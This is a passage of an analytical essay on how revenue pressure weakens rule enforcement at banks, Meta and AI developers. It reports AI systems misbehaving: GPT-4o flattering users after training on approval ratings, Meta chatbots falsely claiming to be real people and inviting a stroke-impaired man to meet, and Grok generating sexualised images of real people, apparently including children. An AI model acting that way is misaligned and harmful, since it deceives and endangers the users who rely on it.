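Even a $25 billion penalty may not deter Meta. New Mexico's lawyers had argued that the company would change only if the penalty affected its share price. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported that the shares were up 2% after the announcement. Investors may have feared a larger sum or expected the appeal to succeed. Either way, the penalty did not put the market pressure on Meta's managers that the state had wanted.

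### When pay follows one task

Deterrence by fines depends on somebody comparing the penalty with the gain. But an employee can neglect a rule without thinking about penalties. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, paying for those tasks can make the worker neglect the others.

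A hypothetical bank clerk has 40 hours a week to divide between selling accounts and checking that customers want and understand them. Each hour of selling earns the bank $100. Each of the first ten hours of checking saves the bank $200 in complaints and refunds, and further checking saves nothing. The bank does best with 30 hours of selling and ten of checking, worth $3,000 + $2,000 = $5,000.

Now the bank pays the clerk a 10% commission on sales and nothing for checking, because prevented complaints are hard to measure. The clerk earns $300 by dividing the week as the bank would like and $400 by selling for all 40 hours. If both tasks are equally tiring, the clerk stops checking. The bank then gets $4,000 before paying the commission, $1,000 less than it could have.

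A larger commission makes the problem worse. At 20%, a conscientious clerk who insists on ten hours of checking gives up $200 a week instead of $100. In the general model, a worker who finds the tasks equally tiring puts effort into both only if an extra hour of each earns the same reward. If one earns more, the worker puts no effort into the other.

The result depends on the tasks competing for the clerk's time. If checking customers also helped the clerk sell, a sales commission would encourage both. It also depends on the clerk being willing to do some checking on a flat salary. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, so they conclude that a fixed wage can sometimes be better for the employer than a commission. They also suggest dividing the work, so that one person sells for a commission and another checks for a salary.

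The bank could also try to measure checking, for example by counting the forms customers sign to confirm they want an account. But the clerk could collect signatures without explaining anything, so a poor measure of safety work can just add a second target to meet.

Nobody in this example decides that customers should get accounts they don't want. The manager who sets the commission wants more sales, and the clerk wants to earn a living. TD Bank's flat budget created a similar problem, because the bank could easily measure the savings but not the money laundering that a new monitoring scenario would have prevented.

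### How breaking a rule becomes normal

Incentives explain why people start to neglect a task, but they don't fully explain why colleagues who see the neglect stop being alarmed by it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan addressed this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people.

Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that gas was damaging the seals. The design did not allow for any damage, so they were not expecting it when it first appeared in 1981. They studied it, decided that the seals had enough margin to cope, and let the flights continue. The seals were damaged again on later flights, but each safe return seemed to confirm the decision, and engineers came to accept more and more damage.

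Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Staff come to treat a departure from the original standard as ordinary, so they believe they are following the rules when they repeat it. Vaughan first suspected that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the launch schedule, but later rejected that explanation. Pressure to launch mattered because it shaped what engineers and managers regarded as a normal risk, and people who had accepted damage on many flights did not think they were gambling with lives.

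This process happens only when the harm is rare, delayed or out of sight. If the seals had failed on every flight, the engineers would have had to stop. At a platform or bank, the harm from safety failures is often out of sight, because the employee who dismissed the alert never meets the person who loses their savings. Similarly, if a bank stops screening some payments and no regulator complains for three years, its managers may conclude that the screening was unnecessary.

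John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) offers a reason why the written rule survives all this. It argues that organisations adopt many formal rules and departments because customers, governments and investors expect to see them. Having the rule earns trust, but following it closely may get in the way of the work, so organisations separate, or "decouple", the rule from the work. Managers avoid inspecting the work too closely, and everyone assumes in good faith that the others are doing their jobs properly.

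A hypothetical factory appoints a safety committee to satisfy its insurer. The committee meets every month and keeps minutes, but it can't stop a machine, and the foreman never hears what it decides. No one has to lie for this to continue. The insurer is satisfied, and the committee's members may believe they are helping.

An executive could decouple on purpose by setting up a powerless committee, but Meyer and Rowan argue that decoupling can also happen without such a plan.

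### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, shows several of these processes at once. Its branch staff opened accounts and ordered cards that customers had not asked for. The bank's rules forbade this, and between 2011 and 2016 it dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles.

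The bank's independent directors then investigated the causes with the help of a law firm and published their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in April 2017. They concluded that the main cause was the sales culture of the division that ran the branches. The division measured success by how many products it sold to each household and ranked its managers against each other. Senior managers knew the targets were hard to meet, and called some of the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only about half the regions to succeed. Employees who fell short risked their careers, so some invented sales.

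The directors also found early warnings. In 2004 an internal investigator reported that cases of employees gaming the sales system had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The investigator suggested that the bank consider reducing or abolishing its sales goals, but the bank kept them for another 12 years.

Senior managers mostly treated each case as the fault of a dishonest employee. John Stumpf, the chief executive, was reassured that only about 1% of staff a year lost their jobs for such misconduct. He could just as easily have taken this as a warning, since a bank that has to dismiss people at a steady rate for the same offence is probably doing something to cause it. The directors found that misconduct rose as the targets became harder and fell after the bank began to lower them. This is better evidence of the targets' effect than the dismissals alone, although publicity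 and closer monitoring may also have contributed to the fall.

The bank earned very little directly from the unwanted accounts. By the time of the 2016 settlement, its consultants had identified about 2.1 million accounts that customers might not have authorised, and the bank had refunded about $2.6 million in fees, a little over $1 per account. The $185 million penalty was about 70 times the refunds. If the bank had compared the fees with any plausible fine, it would have stopped opening the accounts.

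But fees may be the wrong measure of the gain. Wells Fargo told investors how many products it sold per household, and that number helped support its share price, on which its executives' pay partly depended. The directors were also investigating their own company, and prosecutors later reached a harsher view. In a $3 billion settlement in 2020, the bank admitted that leaders of the branch division knew of unlawful gaming as early as 2002. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the division, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. The misconduct probably did not begin as a plan to open fake accounts, but by the end some senior people knew a great deal about it and tried to stop others from finding out.

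Wells Fargo abolished its product sales goals in October 2016. Before that, it had trained staff in ethics and fired those who broke the rules, but kept the goals that pushed them to do so.

### An experiment on bankers' honesty

Some people explain cases like these by saying that banking makes people dishonest. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal (2014) tested this in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*. They randomly divided 128 employees of a large international bank into two groups. One group answered questions about their work at the bank, to bring their professional identity to mind. The other answered questions about everyday matters such as watching television.

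Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Participants knew in advance which side won, and each winning toss could earn them $20. To add competition, the researchers paid only those who reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen participant in an earlier trial. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but an honest group should report wins on about half its tosses.

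The bankers who had answered everyday questions reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had been thinking about their work reported winning 58.2%. If they really won half the time, they misreported about 16% of their losing tosses. The researchers found no such increase in similar tests with employees of other industries and with students.

The two groups of bankers differed by about two-thirds of a coin toss per person, in a small sample from one bank. For *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with several hundred bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Reminding these bankers of their profession did not make them significantly more dishonest. Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks which agree to such a study may have healthier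 cultures than those which refuse. That is possible, but it would also limit what anyone can conclude from the one bank in the original study. The combined evidence doesn't support the general claim that banking makes people dishonest.

The original experiment is more useful as a check on Becker's account. Participants could gain money by lying and had no chance of being punished, so anyone who cared only about *G*, *p* and *F* would have claimed ten wins. The groups' averages were far below ten. Most people seem to put some value on honesty even when lying is profitable. A company therefore can't rely on its staff to break rules for it just because doing so is profitable. It has to make the violation look normal, or divide it into steps that don't feel like lying.

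### Which explanation fits which company

Meta's decisions in late 2024 and 2025 look calculated. Staff compared fines with income, told the vetting team how much revenue it could lose, and declined to punish agencies because of the cost. The strongest evidence comes from Taiwan, where staff compared the fines with Meta's profits and the company then did what it had resisted elsewhere. But the earlier years look more like neglect. In 2022 Meta classed scam adverts as a minor problem and spent little on finding them, and the documents Reuters described don't show anyone weighing fines at that stage. A company can drift into a profitable problem and start calculating when it learns how much a fix would cost.

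Binance's conduct also fits calculation, since its staff made a special effort to keep valuable American traders. Volkswagen's managers chose to cheat after their engineers warned them, although the facts the company admitted include no estimate of the likely fine. Danske fits both drift and calculation, at different times. The bank acquired the customers and left them largely unexamined, and years later, in 2014, its chief executive gave a financial reason for a slow exit.

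TD Bank is the clearest case of drift. Its executives made many decisions about money, such as postponing projects to stay within budget, but there is no sign that they compared the savings with the penalty for failing to stop money laundering. If they had, they might well have spent more. Wells Fargo also drifted at first, but senior people eventually concealed what they knew.

The choice of remedy depends on these differences. If a company is calculating, the authorities can raise the penalty, *F*, or raise the chance of detection, *p*, by looking more often and in places the company doesn't expect. Taiwan did some of both. But a larger penalty also gives the company more reason to hide violations. If the fine is $1 billion, reducing the chance of detection by ten percentage points is worth $100 million to the company. If the fine is $25 billion, the same reduction is worth $2.5 billion.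 Meta tried to lower *p* by cleaning up the searches that regulators ran. Larger fines therefore need to come with better detection and separate penalties for concealment.

When a company is drifting, a fine affects the person dismissing alerts or setting sales targets only after passing through several layers of management. TD paid $37.5 million in 2013 and later stopped adding new scenarios. That fine was small for a bank of its size, so it doesn't prove that a large one would have failed. Still, the more direct remedy is to change what managers measure and who can overrule them. Wells Fargo had to remove the sales goals. TD needed someone who could insist on a larger budget when the number of alerts grew, and who wasn't rewarded for keeping the budget flat.

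Changing what a company measures would do little by itself if the company is calculating that violations pay, because its leaders can choose a measure that makes them look good and ignore the people they have put in charge of safety. Large penalties can help with drift if they lead a board to look for the cause. Relying on either remedy alone would be risky, because investigators often can't tell until years later whether a company calculated or drifted.

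## Where does revenue press on an AI developer's usage policy?

An AI developer writes its usage policy, trains its model to refuse some requests, runs software that looks for violations, and has staff review what the software finds. It then warns, limits or removes customers it finds breaking the policy. Being stricter at any of these stages can cost the company money, usually because it also affects customers who have done nothing wrong.

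### From the written rule to the ban

New usage policies took effect in November 2026 at both OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. When a company forbids a use, it turns away the customers who want it. OpenAI forbids political campaigning and real-money gambling, for example, so it gives up whatever campaigns and betting sites would have paid for those uses.

Anthropic revises its usage policy every year in response to its models' new abilities and customer feedback, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Customers can point out rules that block harmless work, but they also have an interest in looser rules. The latest revision loosened some rules and tightened others. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic lifted its blanket ban on political campaigns using Claude for personalised vote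 targeting and removed journalism from its list of high-risk uses. Anthropic also added controls for machines that Claude operates without human approval. It says that most of the changes clarify existing rules, and there is no public evidence that revenue influenced the changes that loosened them.

The next decision is how readily the model should refuse. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display might be planning a celebration or building a bomb. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses this example to explain how the company trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give the most helpful answer it could within safety limits. OpenAI reports that this made the model both safer and more helpful than training it to refuse. If so, better training can relieve some of the commercial pressure. But the company still has to decide how much detail is safe,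 and more detail will please more customers.

Developers also run classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a piece of text is to break a rule. The company has to choose the score at which the classifier blocks a conversation. Because violations are rare, even an accurate classifier will block many harmless conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. In a million conversations, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones.

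Now suppose the company raises the threshold, so that the classifier catches 60% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. The classifier then blocks only about 500 harmless conversations but misses 40 harmful ones instead of 10. Managers will see complaints fall by about nine-tenths, but they may never learn that the classifier missed 30 more harmful conversations.

A company can avoid part of this trade-off by finding out more about its customers. Anthropic lets security and life-science customers apply for access with adjusted safeguards, so it can keep strict settings for everyone else without losing legitimate researchers. The commercial decision then becomes how carefully to check applicants. OpenAI faces the same decision when it makes exceptions for particular partners. As examples of the factors it considers, it lists the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards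 and the partner's commitments to comply. It doesn't mention how much the partner spends, but the list isn't exhaustive.

The cost of reviewing suspicious activity depends on how many reviewers the developer hires and how much they may read. A hospital, for instance, might want a contract that requires the developer to delete its conversations immediately. That would protect patients' privacy but prevent reviewers from investigating a pattern that builds up over several weeks. If the developer refuses, it may lose the hospital to a rival.

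Finally, the company chooses a penalty. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow down or limit their access, suspend them or remove them permanently. For businesses that connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface (API), Anthropic ties warnings to the level of violations across the whole account, according to its help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. That makes sense for a business with thousands of users, a few of whom will misbehave. But the page doesn't give the thresholds or explain how they change with the size of the account, so outsiders can't tell whether large customers get the kind of extra tolerance that Meta gave its "High Value Accounts".

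Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold, which cuts off employees whose own accounts are in good standing. Doing this to a large customer therefore loses more revenue and harms more innocent people than banning an individual. Both are reasons to hesitate, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which one the company acted on.

### When the developer doesn't know the user

Many people use an AI model without an account with its developer. They may reach it through a cloud provider, which rents out computing and offers models from several developers, or through another company's app. Anthropic applies its usage policy to all of them, but it can't monitor them all equally well. For example, it says it uses automated detection of child abuse images on its "first-party services", which leaves it unclear who checks images submitted elsewhere.

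The problem is greatest with services that resell direct access to models. A model router gives customers one connection to many developers' models. It may send thousands of people's requests to OpenAI under a single key, the code that identifies a paying account. *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, explains that OpenAI then sees only one caller. If one person abuses the model, OpenAI can either block the key, which also cuts off everyone who followed the rules, or leave it open. A reseller can reduce the problem by attaching a different code to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning who they are.

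Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required model routers and similar services to get its approval before they give others direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that approved services must have safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate their enforcement. Huxiu adds that a user banned by one service should not be able to move to another. A company that uses a model only to run features in its own app doesn't need approval but must still follow OpenAI's other rules.

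This partly reverses OpenAI's 2022 decision to let developers launch without waiting for approval. It also seems to serve OpenAI's commercial interests, because OpenAI loses sales to resellers that, according to Huxiu, draw on pools of stolen, leaked or discounted accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price. An audit that Huxiu cites found that such services failed nearly 46% of tests checking whether they supplied the model they advertised, and that their safety behaviour varied unpredictably.

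The harder decisions will involve resellers that bring OpenAI a lot of business. B.ai, a router founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, had more than two million users by July 2026 and lets them log in and pay anonymously. Huxiu argues that B.ai will have to change substantially or give up OpenAI's models, because it can't easily investigate users it can't identify. Huxiu also speculates that OpenAI chose approval over a ban because resellers reach customers that OpenAI can't serve itself, and who would switch to other models if it shut the resellers down.

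Resellers put OpenAI in a position similar to Meta's with its Chinese advertising agencies. OpenAI has set a rule for resellers that Meta's agencies mostly escaped, but it is too early to tell whether OpenAI will enforce it against a large reseller.

### Where the pressure comes from

The pressure is greatest from large business and government contracts, because one customer can ask for an exception and threaten to leave. Governments can do more than withhold their own business. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Such a designation can discourage defence contractors from using a company's models, so giving in may be worth far more than the original contract.

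Consumer subscriptions create a different pressure. A developer wants subscribers to renew, so it has a reason to allow conversations they enjoy and to avoid interrupting them with warnings or age checks. But it also has a reason to limit heavy use, because most subscribers pay a fixed monthly price and every answer costs money to produce. In May 2026 Anthropic gave subscribers a separate credit for running Claude through outside agent tools, which can use far more computing than a person typing questions. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes the change as a sign that such tools may end unlimited subscriptions.

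Advertising would make users' time more valuable to an AI developer, because each extra minute is another chance to show an advert. It would also make advertisers its customers, as they are Meta's. OpenAI already lets merchants sell and promote products through its services, and OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) bans several categories, including pornography. OpenAI may remove any seller for any reason, so it can exclude dishonest sellers, just as Meta could exclude dishonest advertisers. But it may not do so when a seller brings in a lot of money.

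Competition adds to all of these pressures, because a customer who dislikes one developer's rules can go to another. Anthropic forbids erotic chats, while OpenAI's list of prohibited uses bans sexual violence and any sexual content involving minors but has no general ban on erotica. A customer using a router can switch models with almost no effort. OpenAI quickly used the dispute over Claude's subscription limits to court Anthropic's heaviest users. That dispute was about computing costs, not safety, but a rival could do the same after a developer tightened a safety rule.

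Some developers let people download their models and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't see how the models are used or stop anyone from using them. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) studied the licences of models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of the roughly 650,000 models that had a licence, about 12% used one that restricted harmful uses, while about 62% used an ordinary open-source licence. Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen were among the well-known model families without restrictions on harmful uses. McDuff and colleagues also found that tools for checking whether people obey the restrictions in a licence are "severely lacking".

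A developer under revenue pressure can argue that strict rules only send customers to a competitor with looser ones. That argument is reasonable for uses that any model can handle. It is much weaker when the developer's model is better than the alternatives at something dangerous, because refusing then denies the customer help that competitors can't match.

### Why violations may earn an AI developer little

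Showing one more scam advert costs Meta almost nothing, so it keeps nearly all of the extra revenue. An AI developer has to pay for the computing behind every answer. If a fraudster pays $20 a month for a subscription and uses it to run software that consumes $60 of computing, the developer loses $40 a month and would save money by banning the account.

The result is different for customers who pay per request. If a business pays $100,000 a month and costs $60,000 to serve, the developer loses $40,000 a month in profit by banning it. The loss is smaller if the developer is short of computing capacity and can sell what the ban frees up to another customer.

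Misuse can also be expensive for the developer later. If an attacker used a model to build a weapon, the developer could face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers who no longer wanted to be associated with it, which could cost many times what the attacker had paid. Most customers have no interest in prohibited uses. A law firm summarising contracts or a programmer fixing a website would lose nothing if the developer removed every fraudster from its service.

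These are good reasons to doubt that an AI developer would protect violating customers for their fees, but revenue can still weaken enforcement because filters also block people who have done nothing wrong. In the classifier example, they made up more than 98% of the people blocked at the lower threshold, and that percentage rises as violations become rarer. The company can therefore face strong commercial pressure to loosen a filter even if it earns nothing from the people the filter is meant to catch.

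The threat of later consequences may not have much effect either. A victim of a fraudulent email seldom knows that a model helped to write it, let alone which one. In Becker's formula, the penalty may be large but the chance of incurring it is small. The exception is a harm so serious that investigators trace every step, so developers have more reason to guard against weapons than against everyday fraud.

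Accounts that earn little or nothing can still help a company show investors rapid growth, as they did at Wells Fargo. An AI developer that reports its number of users or its total revenue has a similar reason to keep accounts that lose money.

TD Bank is probably a better comparison than Meta for most of an AI developer's business. Like TD, an AI developer can save money by hiring fewer reviewers or loosening a filter, even if it doesn't want the violators' fees. The comparison with Meta fits better where a developer sells advertising, takes money from merchants or depends on large resellers.

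### What developers publish about enforcement

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of safety enforcement because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or opening an account from a country where it doesn't offer Claude. In August 2025 it attributed the bans to violations of its usage policy, but by January 2026 its description also included its other terms and its regional rules. A wider count might explain some of the earlier rise, but not the jump in 2026, which came after the new wording. More customers, better detection or a wave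 of automatically created accounts could each have contributed. Anthropic doesn't separate free accounts from paying ones, so the total doesn't show whether the bans cost it any revenue.

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of appeals. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* repeats these figures from the company's January page. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or nearly 11%. Either it made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it became more willing to correct them. Either way, it was removing at least some legitimate customers, which an observer wouldn't expect from a company that avoided every ban that might cost it money. But these totals wouldn't show whether a company was lenient with a few large accounts while being strict with millions of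 small ones.

Anthropic also publishes reports on particular kinds of misuse. Its September 2026 threat report described state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Such reports show that the company looks for misuse and discloses some of it, but because Anthropic chooses the cases, readers can't tell how much it finds or leaves alone. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), published under European law, gives more systematic information but covers only certain features of the Claude.ai app.

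OpenAI's policy page describes penalties and appeals but gives no totals for bans. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic's enforcement figures and OpenAI's policy page don't include revenue from accounts the company later found in breach, and no other AI developer appears to publish it. Each company could estimate this revenue by adding up what banned customers had paid before their bans. The total would include what many of those customers paid for legitimate use, and it would leave out payments from violators the company hadn't caught or had decided to keep.

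## What does the record of AI developers show so far?

The record of AI developers consists mostly of separate cases. Most became public because a document leaked, the harm was obvious, or a company changed a published rule, so the record probably understates how often companies quietly fail to enforce their rules.

### Promises to the White House

One study compares many companies by the same standard, a set of eight voluntary commitments on AI made to the White House. Fifteen companies signed them in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them.

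Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company takes steps to protect children. They answered all 30 for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each question if the researchers found a document showing that the answer was yes.

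OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A low score can mean that a company broke its promise or kept it without publishing the evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good security reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some signatories largely don't develop models, and Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

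Meta was among the six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, but a method that relies on published documents couldn't have detected the internal chatbot rules that Reuters revealed the following August. The researchers also didn't ask about money, so their scores can't show whether revenue was why a company broke a promise.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta offers AI chatbots to users aged 13 and over. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company's policies prohibit sexualised role play between adults and minors and content that sexualises children. But an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters articles in the Pulitzer Prizes collection. The document defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained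 the chatbots.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently.

These passages look deliberate. They came with sample dialogue, and a separate rule prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so somebody had thought about where the limit should be. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Outsiders normally have to infer a company's operating policy from its conduct, but Meta had written this one down. If the policy Stone described was already in force, the standards were a very narrow reading of it. Meta has also admitted to some under-enforcement.

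Meta had a commercial interest in getting people to spend time with the chatbots. Current and former employees told Reuters that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two people said that in 2024 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg scolded managers for being too cautious about launching digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this.

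Court filings from New Mexico's child-safety case, which Reuters reported in January 2026, support part of that account. According to notes from a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted the companions to be less restricted than staff had proposed. According to other messages, he wanted explicit conversations blocked for younger teenagers. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively.

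This is fairly good evidence that senior leaders pushed for less caution, but it doesn't show that anyone wrote the passages about children to increase revenue.

Meta's standards also had no rule against a chatbot telling users that it was a real person or inviting them to meet, so enforcing the standards would not have prevented either. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man cognitively impaired by a stroke, set out to visit a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was real and given him an address. He fell on the way and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death. After the revision that summer, Meta still allowed chatbots to give false information and to engage in romantic role play with adults.

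### Grok and pictures of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is available inside X, his social network. xAI's acceptable use policy forbade depicting real people "in a pornographic manner" and sexualising children. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

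xAI could have argued that a bikini picture isn't pornographic. That reading wouldn't have covered the images of children.

On 9 January 2026 X began letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok on the network, though people could still make them free on Grok's own app and website. A spokesman for the British prime minister said this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. X said payment would help it hold abusers to account. Payment does help with that, because a card number is harder to fake than an email address, and the restriction must also have reduced the number of images. But like Meta's penalty bids, the restriction put a price on conduct that the company's own rules banned.

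Five days later X announced that it had blocked Grok's account on the network from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. When Reuters reporters tested Grok soon afterwards with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it still produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests. Rival chatbots refused the same kind of request, so a workable fix evidently existed.

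Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January.

Musk had said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This treats xAI like a platform that hosts other people's pictures. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, had questioned that comparison when she spoke to Reuters about Meta's chatbot standards. She said that a company producing such material itself raises a different moral question from one that lets users post it.

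This is a case of under-enforcement, at least for the images of children. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that Musk had been pushing to make Grok more popular and had promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent with the chatbot. That report documents an interest in usage, but no published record shows xAI deciding to tolerate the images to gain subscriptions, so a revenue motive is only inferred.

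### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

By early 2025 OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, included a rule against flattering users. On 25 April the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that broke this rule badly. ChatGPT praised poor ideas, fed users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

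In a post on 2 May, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. During training, a model's answers receive scores, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the ones that scored well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new score had weakened the effect of an existing score that had been limiting flattery.

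OpenAI also had a chance to stop the release. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of its release tests measured flattery, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that this version had won the trial partly because people who used it were more likely to return the next day. The newspaper also reported that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned against it.

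The influence of usage measures is therefore well documented, partly by OpenAI itself. Linking the launch to revenue requires a further inference, because most people use ChatGPT without paying and OpenAI gains from their return visits mostly indirectly. Nobody has published a record of staff citing income as the reason for the launch.

On the evidence so far, this was closer to an honest error than to erosion, because OpenAI lacked a test for the problem and reversed the update within days. But it was the kind of error Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts, because OpenAI could count approval and return visits, while the experts who objected had only an impression. The company promised afterwards to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

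OpenAI was still under pressure to increase ChatGPT's usage. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that the company set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Military customers

Before 2024 OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. On 10 January 2024 the company deleted those words in a general rewrite, but kept its bans on developing weapons and harming people. In its changelog, OpenAI described the new policy as clearer and more specific to each service, and didn't mention the deletion. The Intercept, a news site, reported it two days later. OpenAI then said that some national security work, such as developing cybersecurity tools with a Pentagon research agency, fitted its mission.

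Google went further in February 2025 and removed its whole list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. The list was part of its AI principles, which dated from 2018, when employees had protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. Two Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

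Both companies revised their rules openly, though OpenAI's change was visible only to people who compared the two texts. Both also stood to gain financially. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. The timing makes a commercial motive plausible, but neither company cited one, and the reasons they did give could have been sincere.

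Anthropic's agreements with the Pentagon had never included using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. This led to a dispute because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called this a commonsense request and said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Common Dreams. He threatened to end the partnership and declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

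Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand, as Fortune (2026) reported. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He objected to domestic surveillance on principle, but he objected to autonomous weapons because he considered today's AI too unreliable for them. Anthropic could therefore drop the second objection without contradicting itself once it judged AI reliable enough.

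President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic, and the Pentagon carried out its threat, relying on two different laws. Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Critics doubted that the wording did this. OpenAI amended the agreement within days, and Altman conceded that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

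The courts have split over Anthropic's treatment. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one of the two designations was unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Her ruling still lets the Pentagon choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

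On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The dissenting judge thought the law was meant for suppliers who might sabotage a product, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

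Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October. By then the dispute had little practical effect on the Pentagon's own systems. The Pentagon's chief technology officer had said in September that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models and the rest would follow by the end of that month.

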